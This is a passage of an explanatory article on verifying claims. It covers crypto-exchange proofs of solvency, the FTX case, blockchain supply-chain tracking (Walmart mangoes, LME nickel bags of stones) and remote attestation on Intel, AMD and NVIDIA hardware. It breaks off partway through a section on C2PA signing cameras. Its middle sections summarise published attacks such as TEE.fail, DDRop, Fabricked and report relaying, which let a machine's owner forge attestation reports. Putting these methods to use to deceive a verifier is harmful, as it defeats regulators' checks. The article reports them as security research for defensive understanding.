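Binance, another large exchange, introduced a zero-knowledge proof on 10 February 2023. Within four days, *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023) reported a critical flaw. The software packed three figures for each coin into one large number: customers' total holdings, their total debts and the coin's price. This works only if each figure stays within its allotted range, and the software checked the first two but not the price. An oversized price could change the total debts, so that fake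 customers with huge debts reduced what the exchange appeared to owe, as the −50 account did in the earlier example. The system was meant to exclude such accounts. Binance fixed the flaw after the team demonstrated it. Ciattaglia and colleagues did not accuse Binance of exploiting the flaw, but concluded that nobody could confirm the proofs made before the repair.

### How many customers have to check

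A range proof does not protect a customer who has no leaf. If the exchange leaves Carla out, it can publish a total of 70, and only Carla can detect the omission.

Suppose an exchange drops 100 customers and each has a 1% chance of checking, independently of the others. The chance that none checks is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one notices is about 63%. For k dropped customers who each check with probability p, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

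The chance of detection depends heavily on p, the share of customers who check. *LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 100 customers dropped from ten million. If between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 customers check, the chance is only 1% to 10%, but if one in 20 check, it exceeds 99%. These participation rates are assumptions. To encourage more customers to check, the paper proposes replacing the tree with a readable public list, in which balances appear as standard amounts under coded names. A customer with 3.12 bitcoins would look for three entries of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01, and anyone could add up the whole list. For ten million customers, the file is about 5 GB. Only a trial at a real exchange could show whether an easier check would bring in many more people.

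Even a respectable average rate can mislead, because the formula assumes that the exchange leaves customers out without knowing who checks and that a single complaint exposes it. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) drops both assumptions. Customers usually fetch their proofs from the exchange's own website, so the exchange can see who checks and leave out people who never do. Ciattaglia and colleagues noted the same weakness at Binance. Because some complaints will result from user error, the exchange can also dismiss a few by blaming the user.

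Jump Crypto's model supposes that 5% of customers are the checking kind and that a fifth of these check in any one round, for an overall rate of 1%. It gives the number of accounts an exchange could drop with a 90% chance of getting away with it:

| | One complaint exposes the exchange | It takes 50 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange cannot predict who checks | 10 | 4,122 |
| The exchange predicts almost perfectly | 1,054 | 411,795 |

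Jump Crypto does not claim that the last figure is realistic. But a builder can address both causes by having someone other than the exchange distribute the proofs and by naming an independent body to investigate complaints. Jump Crypto also suggests using undercover auditors who hold ordinary accounts.

Dagher and colleagues point out that an exchange that leaves out its largest account is no more likely to be caught than one that leaves out its smallest, if both owners are equally likely to check. Large customers probably check more often, but one of them could agree to stay silent in return for being paid first. If that customer holds half the deposits, the exchange's published debt falls by half and every other customer's check still passes.

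A customer who finds her account missing may also be unable to prove it. Customers log in with passwords and sign nothing, so an outsider cannot tell a cheated customer from someone lying out of a grudge. Regular balance statements signed by the exchange would give her some evidence.

Despite these weaknesses, completeness is unusually easy to check at exchanges, because each missing entry belongs to a customer who knows the right figure and stands to lose money. Nobody is in that position when a chimney is unmetered or a computing site is undeclared.

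### Borrowing coins for the day

The proof of assets has its own weakness, because holding the private key to coins proves control of them but not ownership. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) warns that colluding firms could lend each other coins for a one-time proof. A proof describes the blockchain at a single moment, so the loan can be short. At an interest rate of 10% a year, borrowing $1 billion for one day costs about $274,000. The lender may not even have to transfer the coins, since signing the exchange's message with the lender's key can be enough.

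Provisions includes an optional defence against exchanges that share coins. Each exchange publishes a tag for every address it counts. The same private key always gives the same tag, but the tag does not reveal the address. If two exchanges count the same coins, their tags match. However, the exchanges must all run the proof on the same block, and the tags cannot reveal that coins were borrowed from a lender that is not an exchange. Dagher and colleagues consider the underlying problem fundamental, because no cryptographic system can prove that a company intends to give customers their money back.

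Timing helps more, because an auditor can name a past date without warning, and the exchange cannot go back and move borrowed coins into its addresses. An outside owner of coins can still help the exchange cheat by signing for the owner's own addresses. Frequent proofs also make cheating more expensive. In Carter's list in *Proof of Reserves*, the entries for 2022 and early 2023 range from twice a year at Kraken to daily at Deribit. An exchange with a $1 billion hole and a daily proof would need the loan all year, at a cost of $100 million. Even daily proofs fall short of the unbroken record that nuclear inspectors want.

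### What FTX hid

FTX, one of the largest exchanges, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled the trading firm Alameda Research. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that in August 2019 he had FTX's software changed so that Alameda's customer account could go below zero (del Valle, 2022, *How SBF allegedly used his hedge fund as his "personal piggy bank"*). This gave Alameda practically unlimited credit from other customers' money.

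By mid-2022 Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion. The Block's *FTX used 'weird Korean account' to mask Alameda liabilities, CFTC says* (2022) reports that the derivatives regulator alleged Bankman-Fried had the debt moved to an account without an Alameda label. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

Like the −50 leaf, that account had a negative balance, but in the billions. In a sum tree without range proofs, FTX could have included it and lowered its published total by that amount. Range proofs would have kept it out, and FTX would have had to show assets for everything it owed customers or leave some of their accounts out of the tree.

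By the end, FTX could hardly have proved that it held enough bitcoin to cover customer claims. John Ray, who took over as chief executive, wrote that FTX.com had 105 bitcoins left against claims of nearly 100,000, according to Blockworks' *FTX CEO says former exchange faces $9B in government claims*. Customers had been withdrawing coins in a panic before he arrived, so the shortage may have looked less extreme earlier in the year.

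Dollars would have been harder to prove, because a bank balance is not visible on a blockchain and a verifier would need the bank's word for it. Unchained reports the bankruptcy team's estimate that FTX owed customers $8.7 billion, of which more than $6.4 billion was ordinary currency and stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens designed to hold a fixed value. The SEC's complaint, reposted by HackerNoon, says customers' money was going to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. A genuine statement from FTX's own bank would not have covered those accounts.

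Reserve proofs do not measure other parts of the fraud. Alameda had borrowed from outside lenders, and when they recalled their loans in spring 2022, it drew more heavily on FTX customers' funds. A tree of customer balances does not include such loans, whether the exchange or its sister firm owes them. Alameda also held large amounts of overvalued tokens connected with FTX, according to the SEC's *Samuel Bankman-Fried*. A proof that accepted such tokens at their market price could have shown a surplus that would disappear once anyone tried to sell them. FTX could also easily have borrowed coins from Alameda on the day of a snapshot.

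Regular proofs with range checks would probably have exposed FTX's shortage of coins sooner, or forced its managers into more elaborate deceptions involving more people, but they would not have shown where the money went.

### Reserve reports after FTX

Other exchanges hurried to reassure their customers. By 21 December 2022, exchanges including Binance, BitMEX, Bybit, Gate.io, Kraken and OKX had systems for checking solvency, according to Jump Crypto. Some hired accountants, but the accounting firm Mazars paused work for all its cryptocurrency clients within weeks of Binance hiring it, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies*. Binance then relied on customers to check for themselves, as Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency* reports.

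In March 2023, staff at the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, warned investors against relying on accountants' reserve reports. Their *Investor Advisory* (2023) explains that these reports are not audits and probably do not address the company's liabilities or whether it borrowed the assets. They also do not cover what happens to the assets afterward. In one common engagement, the company's managers choose the procedures and the accountant reports only what those procedures found.

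In November 2022, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had instead argued that exchanges should supplement licences, audits and their managers' reputations with cryptographic proofs, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin proposed using zk-SNARKs to verify exchange reserves*. FTX gives his argument some support, since its managers deceived the professionals as well. The bankruptcy team accused them of lying to banks and auditors and signing false documents, according to Finance Magnates' *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered*.

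The PCAOB's objection about liabilities is strongest against reports that cover only assets. A sound tree with range proofs also addresses what the exchange owes its customers, and millions of customers can test that list in a way that an auditor working from the company's records cannot. But customers cannot read a loan agreement or ask a bank who owns an account, as an auditor can. A verifier should want both customer checks and an audit, with an outsider choosing the date.

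Recent laws rely mainly on conventional supervision. The European Union's crypto regulation, MiCA, has applied to exchanges since the end of 2024. It requires any exchange that holds customers' coins to keep them separate from its own. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to publish their reserves monthly and have an accounting firm examine the figures. Neither law requires a cryptographic proof that a list of customers is complete.

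Some developers would rather remove the need for such a list. L2BEAT, which assesses blockchain projects, describes an exchange called Lighter whose users can withdraw without the operator's cooperation, using a zero-knowledge proof of their last recorded account value. However, the value of any open trade still depends on prices from an outside supplier, whose signatures the blockchain does not check.

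## Records that people type in: blockchain tracking of goods

A bitcoin exists only as an entry on a blockchain, so an exchange cannot claim coins at an address where the blockchain shows none. Goods such as mangoes and nickel exist outside any ledger, so someone has to record them, usually by typing or scanning a label, and that person can record a tonne that does not exist.

### What a shared ledger adds

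The firms in a supply chain normally keep separate records, so to trace a box of fruit, a shop asks its distributor, who asks the importer, and so on back to the farm. With a shared ledger, they all write to one list, and several of them hold copies. Each block of entries includes a hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would produce hashes that no longer match the other copies. Companies generally use permissioned ledgers, which only approved members can write to.

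A shared record helps settle disputes over paperwork. Supply Chain Digest's *Walmart Canada Shows Practical Success in Using Blockchain in Logistics* (2022) reports that the share of freight invoices with data discrepancies fell from 70% to 1%, although the firms first had to agree on every calculation and business rule. Both parties to a freight invoice know something about the trip and have money at stake, so each has a reason to correct the other.

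The ledger does not solve the oracle problem, because the first entry may be false. It also cannot ensure that an entry continues to match the goods it describes.

### One load of mangoes

Suppose a farm with 20 certified hectares sends 10 tonnes of organic mangoes to a shop abroad. People or scanners make an entry at each stage, and any entry can be wrong without looking unusual.

| Stage | Entry | What could go wrong | How it looks on the ledger |
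|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | A worker enters the field, date and weight on a handheld device | The fruit came from a neighbour's uncertified trees | An ordinary harvest |
| Certification | The farm uploads its organic certificate | The farm uses one certificate for two loads | Two certified loads |
| Packhouse | A scanner reads the label on each crate | Someone has moved the labels to other crates | An ordinary scan |
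| Transport | A driver confirms the container number | A thief has swapped the load | An unbroken series of handovers |
| Import warehouse | A clerk enters the weight on arrival | The clerk copied it from the paperwork | Two weights that agree |
| Shop | An employee scans the crates | The shop has topped them up with other fruit | A full history from field to shelf |

The ledger by itself can detect only one of these, the doubled certificate. If the software records that a certificate covers 10 tonnes and subtracts each load, it will reject the second load. But the farm can use the certificate again on paper or on another company's platform, much as two exchanges can count the same coins if they don't compare records.

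Scanners prevent typing errors, but they read the label, not the fruit. Tags and seals are meant to keep each label with its fruit, with varying success. If the shop then made a zero-knowledge proof that all its organic mangoes came from certified farms, the proof would verify in every row of the table.

### Walmart's mangoes and Maersk's containers

The best-known trial traced mangoes. LF Decentralized Trust's *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain* (2019) describes how Frank Yiannas, then Walmart's head of food safety, bought a packet of sliced mangoes and asked his team to find the farm they came from. The team phoned and emailed suppliers, and the search took almost seven days. Walmart and IBM then built a ledger to which suppliers uploaded data through a web page, and tracing mangoes with it took 2.2 seconds.

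Asking people for records took seven days, while searching records that suppliers had already entered took 2.2 seconds. Neither figure measures whether the records were accurate. An ordinary database could presumably have been as fast. Yiannas preferred a blockchain because Walmart's earlier traceability systems had been centralised and had never scaled.

Speed matters in a food scare. An outbreak of E. coli in romaine lettuce in 2018 made 150 people ill, and the search for its source lasted weeks, according to Fortune (2018). Growers have little reason to lie about which field a lettuce came from before anyone knows that it is contaminated. Sellers have more reason to lie about an organic label or a claim about origin, because a false entry can raise the price. In a parallel trial with pork in China, suppliers uploaded certificates of authenticity. The blockchain prevents later changes to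 the certificate file, but someone could still sell other pork under it.

In September 2018 Walmart told its suppliers of leafy greens to join IBM Food Trust, the network that grew out of the trials. The data they had to collect included field locations and harvest times, according to Trellis. PYMNTS's *Walmart Puts Pricey Blockchain Food Tracking Platform On Ice*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that many small suppliers struggled with the system and that Walmart added only one more item to its produce tracking in four years. IBM stopped selling its Supply Chain Intelligence Suite on 14 May 2025. IBM (2022) had listed Food Trust as part of that suite.

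TradeLens, a platform for shipping documents that IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced in 2018, ended sooner. Maersk (2022) said that the partners had built a viable platform but had not achieved "the need for full global industry collaboration", and that the platform had not reached commercial viability. The partners planned to take it offline by the end of March 2023. Neither project's troubles had much to do with false entries, so they are weak evidence about how common such entries were. They show how hard it is to get every firm in a chain to record anything, and the history of the goods is incomplete if a firm stays out.

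### Diamonds and batteries

Diamonds are better suited to tracking on a ledger than mangoes are, because a stone can be recognised by its own features. Everledger, founded in 2015, began by tracking diamonds and later expanded to batteries and art. It filed for administration, a form of insolvency, in 2023. Ledger Insights reports that the company had received only £1.6 million of a £5.7 million funding deal.

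De Beers, the diamond producer, has had more success with its platform, Tracr. Rapaport reported that the pilot tracked 100 high-value diamonds from mine to shop and gave each an identity record with its weight, colour, clarity and images. GIA (2026), a non-profit diamond-grading institute, says that Tracr now has records of more than five million rough diamonds, about two-thirds of De Beers' rough production by value. GIA has agreed to buy 30% of Tracr.

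Comparing a diamond with its record is a much better check than reading a label on a crate. But cutting changes a rough diamond's shape and weight, so someone has to link the polished stone to the rough one. The record begins when De Beers registers its own diamonds. GIA can examine whether a stone matches its description, but the buyer still relies largely on the producer to say which mine it came from.

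From 18 February 2027, the European Union will require records of this kind for electric-car batteries and several other types, which must carry a QR code that leads to a "battery passport". The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (2026) counts 71 data points, not all of them mandatory. According to the European Commission's *Batteries*, the company that places the finished battery on the market must create the passport and maintain the detailed data. That company will often depend on its suppliers for facts about materials. CDX's *EU Commission Holds Second Industry Webinar on Battery Digital Product Passport* (2026) reports a survey of 91 industry participants in which only 15% felt very confident that the necessary data would be available in time.

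The passport will also start before some of the checks behind it. CDX's *EU Postpones Battery Regulation Due Diligence Obligations to 2027* (2025) reports that the EU has postponed until 18 August 2027 the duty of battery companies to investigate their supply chains for cobalt and other materials. The battery maker ElevenEs notes that a technical standard on data authentication was still under vote in July 2026. Authenticated data can still be wrong, for example if someone entered the wrong cobalt mine.

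### Stones in the nickel bags

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had a reliable register of ownership long before anyone proposed a blockchain for metals. Traders who hold an LME contract until it expires receive a warrant, which gives them ownership of a particular parcel of metal in an approved warehouse. *LME rocked by new nickel scandal after finding bags of stones* (Farchy, Burton and Hunter, 2023) explains that the exchange creates the warrants itself and transfers them digitally. This protects traders against the forged paperwork that is common elsewhere in the trade. In 2017, banks lost more than $300 million on fake receipts for nickel in Asian warehouses outside the LME's system.

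In March 2023 the London Metal Exchange cancelled nine of 6,337 nickel warrants. *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023) said only that the metal did not meet the contract's specifications. The bags, in a Rotterdam warehouse run by the company Access World, contained stones. The register listed them as 54 tonnes of nickel, worth about $1.3 million, belonging to the bank JPMorgan, and nobody has suggested that it was wrong about the owner.

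Buyers found the stones by weighing the bags. The trading companies Trafigura and Stratton Metals had bought bags from the same warehouse, and the weights on delivery did not match the paperwork (Taipei Times, 2023). *The world's top metals trader is stuck in another nickel-shipment snafu* (De Mott) reports that Trafigura's bags had travelled as far as New Orleans by then. A search of the Rotterdam warehouse then turned up the bags behind JPMorgan's warrants.

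Either the bags already held stones when they arrived several years earlier, or someone later stole the nickel and replaced it with stones. Access World thought theft was more likely, because it had a record of weighing the bags on arrival. The register would look the same whether the first entry was false from the start or became false when the nickel was stolen.

LME rules required the warehouse to weigh all metal before issuing a warrant. They also required an annual audit of the stock, as Home (2023) points out in *The return of the London Metal Exchange's nickel curse*. But warehouses typically weighed bagged nickel only once, on entry, and checked that the seals were intact without looking inside the bags.

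Warehouse staff around the world then checked every bag of LME nickel, in some cases by kicking it, and found no more stones. The exchange took this as support for its existing procedures for checking metal on arrival, according to London Metal Exchange's *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks* (2023), but it still tightened them two months after the discovery. Engineering News' *LME to require warehouses to feel their nickel bags after heist* reports that warehouses now had to use tests such as magnets, metal detectors and feeling the bags from outside. The exchange also asked them to weigh bags on the way out.

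### Checking the entries against the goods

The buyers' weighing worked because they had paid for nickel and took a new measurement. Comparing entries from several firms is useful when each firm takes its own measurement and would lose money from an error. If the packhouse, the driver and the importer all copy the farm's figure, the ledger has four matching entries but only one measurement. Entries from firms that share an owner or the profit from a fraud add little further evidence.

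Mass balance compares totals. For certified goods, the rule is:

sales + closing stock ≤ opening stock + production + purchases

Suppose the mango farm's 20 hectares can yield at most 10 tonnes each, and it starts and ends the year with no stock and buys no certified fruit. If it sells 260 tonnes as organic, at least 60 tonnes came from somewhere else. A ledger makes this sum easy, and the sealed balances that Dagher and colleagues used for crypto exchanges could in principle let a certifier check it without seeing individual sales. But the limit on production has to come from outside the ledger, such as from an inspector's measurement of the land. The check also misses any fraud that keeps sales within that limit. After a poor harvest of 150 tonnes, the farm could buy 50 tonnes of ordinary mangoes, report a harvest of 200 and pass.

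Mass balance also doesn't show where the materials in a particular item came from, and some rules explicitly allow for this. cash.ch's *EU-Kommission will britische Zölle auf E-Autos abwenden* describes a European Commission proposal that would let carmakers assign, on paper, batteries that meet the rules of origin to cars exported to Britain, whichever batteries the cars actually contain. This may be good enough if the aim is to support European battery factories, but it would not satisfy a driver who wants no cobalt from a certain mine in her own car.

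Laboratory tests are done on the item itself. Soil and water leave a pattern of isotopes and trace elements in a crop, and a laboratory can compare that pattern with reference samples from the claimed region. These tests are better at ruling out a distant origin than at distinguishing neighbouring farms, and the sample has to come from the load in question.

Inspectors can also check a random sample of the goods, but they are likely to miss a small fraud. With nine bad warrants among 6,337, an inspector who checked 100 at random would have had about a 13% chance of finding one, and would have had to check about 1,400 to raise that to 90%. Penalties can partly make up for the low chance of detection. If a cheat who gets caught loses the gain and pays a fine, and he cares only about the average outcome, a 13% risk deters him only if the fine is more than about six and a half times the gain.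 Weighing every bag on the way out is probably cheaper than relying on large random checks or heavy fines.

Supporters of shared ledgers reply that a permanent false entry at least makes its author accountable, and they are partly right. A farm that has signed for 10 tonnes from a particular field cannot later produce a different record, and investigators who catch one false entry can check the farm's other entries. But a signed delivery note, with a copy for each party, gives much of the same protection, and a login shared by a whole packhouse identifies only the company. Somebody also has to show that the entry was false, which is difficult once the mangoes have been eaten.

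Accountability is weakest when someone swaps the goods after a true entry. If a thief emptied the bags in Rotterdam, the only signature on record belongs to a warehouse that may have weighed real nickel. Weighing the bags again at each handover would help more, because it would narrow down when the swap happened and who was responsible for the bags at the time.

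## Hardware that vouches for what it runs

A factory can replace the clerk who types in readings with a computer that collects them from the meter, but the regulator then needs to know which program the computer runs. The factory owns the machine and could install a program that multiplies every reading by 0.9. Remote attestation addresses this problem by having a chip sign a report on the software it has loaded, for a verifier elsewhere to check.

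Attestation can also replace a zero-knowledge proof. The factory's computer could add up the secret readings inside a protected area and sign only the total. This takes far less computation than a proof, but it is only as secure as the chip.

Chip makers call such a protected area a trusted execution environment. The main versions for servers are Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks access by the rest of the computer, including the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one server.

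### How remote attestation works

Suppose the regulator has read the source code of a program that adds up emissions, and wants to check that the factory's server runs exactly that program.

1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it places a secret inside. The chip derives a private signing key from the secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. At start-up, the chip hashes the program as it loads. The result is called the measurement.
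3. The regulator sends a fresh random number, so that the factory cannot reuse last month's report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the random number, the versions of its own firmware and settings such as whether debugging is on.
5. The regulator checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key and confirms that nobody has revoked them. It then compares the measurement with the hash of its own copy of the program, and the firmware versions with those the manufacturer considers safe.

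If the chip's protections hold and every check passes, the regulator knows that a genuine chip loaded this program, but not that the readings came from the chimney. The factory could lower the readings with a small device on the cable between the meter and the server. Moving the chip into the meter, much as some phones sign photographs, would remove that cable, but the factory could still dilute the gas at the probe. The report also doesn't show which building the chip is in or who can open the case.

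The manufacturer needs to be trustworthy too. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the manufacturer knows either the signing key or the secret from which the chip derives that key. It could therefore, in principle, forge a report from any of its chips.

### Attesting a GPU

Graphics processors, or GPUs, do most of the heavy computation in AI. A GPU gets its work from a program on a host processor, so a verifier needs evidence about both chips.

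NVIDIA describes how attestation works for its Blackwell GPUs in confidential-computing mode. Each GPU has a private signing key that is fused into it at manufacture and never exposed to software. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the GPU's signed report and measurements from the host, which uses Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with a manifest of approved values. If they match, the customer can release secrets into the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts an AI model. In NVIDIA's own tests with a large language model, turning on this mode reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%.

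The check usually happens only once, at start-up. It also depends heavily on the host, because the GPU's report contains little information about the program that will send work to the GPU. If someone can forge the host's report, an unprotected program can present a genuine GPU's report as its own.

### TEE.fail and other attacks on server memory

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers published in October 2025, breaks the assumption that a chip's owner cannot learn its signing key. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

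The memory is encrypted, but on these servers the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form, so someone watching the memory traffic can see when a value repeats. While the processor signs a report, it fetches entries from a small table, and its choice of entries depends on a secret number. Chuang, Seto and colleagues used the pattern of fetches in *TEE.fail* to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

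The equipment cost under $1,000, although earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. The researchers used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their Intel machine was fully up to date and had the highest trust status. With its key, they could sign a report for any program running on any unprotected computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU work outside the protected environment.

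Related attacks used the same kind of board. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, compares two that appeared shortly before TEE.fail. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts for the newest attack. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic |
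| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159, without labour | Discards writes, so that old data stays in place |

In each case the researchers announced the attack themselves. A verifier would have had little chance of noticing it, because a forged report with a valid signature passes the same checks as a genuine one.

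### Key extraction and signing oracles

DDRop produces false reports without extracting a key. The attacker starts their own virtual machine, running any program they like. They discard certain writes to gain access to memory that Intel's firmware normally controls, then replace the stored measurement with that of a trusted program. The firmware signs the false measurement, so the attacker can use the server as a signing oracle. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it.

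A factory using a signing oracle needs the altered server to sign each false report, so the reports stop if the regulator takes the server away. A factory that has extracted the key could remove the board, hand the server over for inspection and keep signing reports on a laptop.

An extracted key is also much worse than one false reading. If diluted gas makes the meter show 27 tonnes instead of 30, the annual total is wrong by 3 tonnes, and the factory has to interfere again the next day. With a signing meter's key, the factory could sign any figure every day until someone revokes the key. The regulator's random numbers don't prevent this, because whoever has the key can sign those as well.

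Intel's certificate ties each key to one chip, so if ten factories shared a stolen key, all their reports would appear to come from the same chip. A regulator that recorded chip identities could notice this, but it wouldn't notice if one factory misused the key from its own server.

Sharing a key among many machines makes a theft more damaging. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts confidential with a master key stored on every validating computer. They obtained the key for the whole network by breaking into one computer.

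AMD's processors limit the damage from some thefts by changing the signing key with each security update. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root seed S₂₅₅ and hashes repeatedly, so that S₂₅₄ = H(S₂₅₅), S₂₅₃ = H(S₂₅₄), and so on. Firmware with security version 7 receives S₇. It can compute S₆ but not S₈, which would require reversing the hash. If a thief breaks version 7, the regulator can require reports from version 8.

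Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this scheme on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root seed using software alone. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses involved but had not properly blocked writes. With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, so requiring a newer version no longer helps. They demonstrated the attack only on this generation, and a regulator could refuse reports from it.

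### False initialisation on AMD servers

Another software attack, Fabricked, showed that a server could report a secure start without having started securely. A security processor inside each AMD chip sets up a table that controls access to protected memory. The security processor's writes travel over internal connections, and the motherboard's firmware configures part of the routing. The server's operator can replace this firmware, so AMD treats it as untrusted and relies on the security processor to check the configuration.

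Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that altered firmware could misroute those writes, so the table was never properly set up but SEV-SNP still reported success. The operator could then read and change protected memory, turn on debugging and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported a 100% success rate in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The team told AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its security guidance in April 2026, with firmware updates for three generations of processors.

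XCA's *Mior* (2026) soon followed with a successor attack, which sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The initialisation checks pass even though critical protections are missing. AMD has issued firmware dated 12 August to counter Mior and plans to supply server makers with a platform update in December, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

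A program that starts correctly may still not run as written. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how a hypervisor could redirect a running program inside a protected virtual machine. The start-up measurement would not change. A factory could in principle load the approved program and then divert it before it calculated the total. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released updates in July and October 2025.

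### Relaying a report from a genuine machine

A dishonest owner may be able to cheat without breaking any chip. The verifier usually receives the report over a TLS connection, and has to know that the connection ends inside the machine that signed the report. Attested TLS protocols are supposed to guarantee this. If they fail, the owner can pass the regulator's random number to a genuine machine, return its signed answer and handle the data on another computer.

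SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research on this problem led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection, and none prevented a relay. A client could check a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

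Sakurai is less pessimistic about the stronger designs, which put the server's TLS certificate into the signed report. A relay then works only if a private key has leaked, which Sakurai argues would take a physical attack. But Sakurai sets aside bugs in the protected program, which can also leak keys. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead binds the report to data specific to the current connection, so security depends less on a reusable key. This requires no changes to existing applications, which suggests that relays will be easier to fix than memory encryption.

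A repaired protocol would show the regulator which machine it was talking to. But the factory could still answer the regulator's questions from an honest server that isn't connected to the real meter.

### Why the makers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks, including the interposer attacks, out of scope for their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigation. By contrast, *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports that AMD accepted its software attack on SEV-SNP as in scope and issued an advisory.

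This position is reasonable for the product's main market. A bank that rents a cloud server wants protection from hacked software and curious administrators, and relies on the cloud company's guards and locks to keep strangers away from the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that a technician, a supplier or a government order could still provide the brief access that DDRop needs.

The party under inspection in a compliance check may own both the server and the building. It controls the firmware and the hypervisor, can open the case at any time, and may face a fine far larger than $1,000. The makers' threat model excludes this party, even though it is the one the regulator is worried about. Some blockchain networks have the same problem because they let anyone join with a machine at home if it presents a valid report.

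TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks, which would stop DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this mode would not stop an owner from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. A factory could deceive its regulator with that forgery alone.

### Making attestation work against the owner

Better memory encryption would remove the weakness that all four interposers exploit. Intel's older SGX for personal computers encrypted data differently at every write, which resisted this class of attack. Intel gave this up on servers when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A processor could detect old data by keeping a tree of hashes over its memory, with the root inside the chip, but the tree takes time and space to maintain. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair the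 current encryption engine with a software update, so owners would have to buy new processors.

Revocation works on existing machines, but only after someone discovers the theft, and going through the manufacturer can be slow. Sakurai therefore proposes that a trusted organisation keep its own list of approved chips, with a signed certificate for each chip's identity number. The organisation would withdraw a certificate as soon as it had doubts. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. A key stolen from a chip that is not on the list is useless, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip.

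Intel and AMD offer similar endorsements for their own processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, maintains a shared register that links chips to physical locations. Its members may visit a machine before voting on whether to add it. All these lists depend on whoever guards the machines, so a regulator gains nothing if the factory vouches for its own server.

A tamper-responding enclosure would protect a server that has to stay on the factory's premises. Banks already keep important keys in boxes that erase them when sensors detect someone opening or drilling into the case. To stop an interposer, the enclosure would have to surround the memory as well as the processor. This is practical for a small computer attached to a meter, but harder for AI servers. The GPUs in NVIDIA's tests could draw up to 1,100 watts each, so a server with eight would have to shed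 almost 9 kilowatts of heat without leaving an opening for tools.

Two governments checking each other might also distrust the chip's manufacturer, especially if it is based in one of their countries. They could buy 20 chips together and take apart 10 chosen at random. If someone had altered two of the 20, the governments would have about a 76% chance of picking at least one of them, but the examiners would still have to recognise the alteration. A design flaw like the one behind Fabricked would be in all 20. Taking chips apart would also not reveal whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of the keys, so the governments would probably want to load their own.

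A cheaper option for the factory's regulator is to have the program that adds up emissions run in a data centre the factory does not control, on a chip from an approved list. The factory would then have no access to the processor or its memory, so to cheat it would have to falsify the readings before they left the site.

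## Cameras that sign pictures at capture

An instrument on the factory's premises can protect its readings from later changes by signing them as it takes them. Cameras are the best-documented instruments of this kind. Suppose the regulator asks the factory for a weekly photograph of the meter's display and the unbroken seal on its case. The factory could edit an old picture or generate one with AI, so the regulator wants a camera that signs each picture at capture.

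### What a C2PA camera signs

Most signing cameras now follow C2PA, an open industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. As *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) explains, the standard stores signed facts about a picture, called assertions, in a block of metadata called a manifest. The Hacker News (2025) uses the consumer name for such manifests, Content Credentials. In simplified form, a camera makes one as follows:

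1. Its software turns the raw sensor data into a finished picture.
2. It hashes the picture file, leaving out the space reserved for the manifest.
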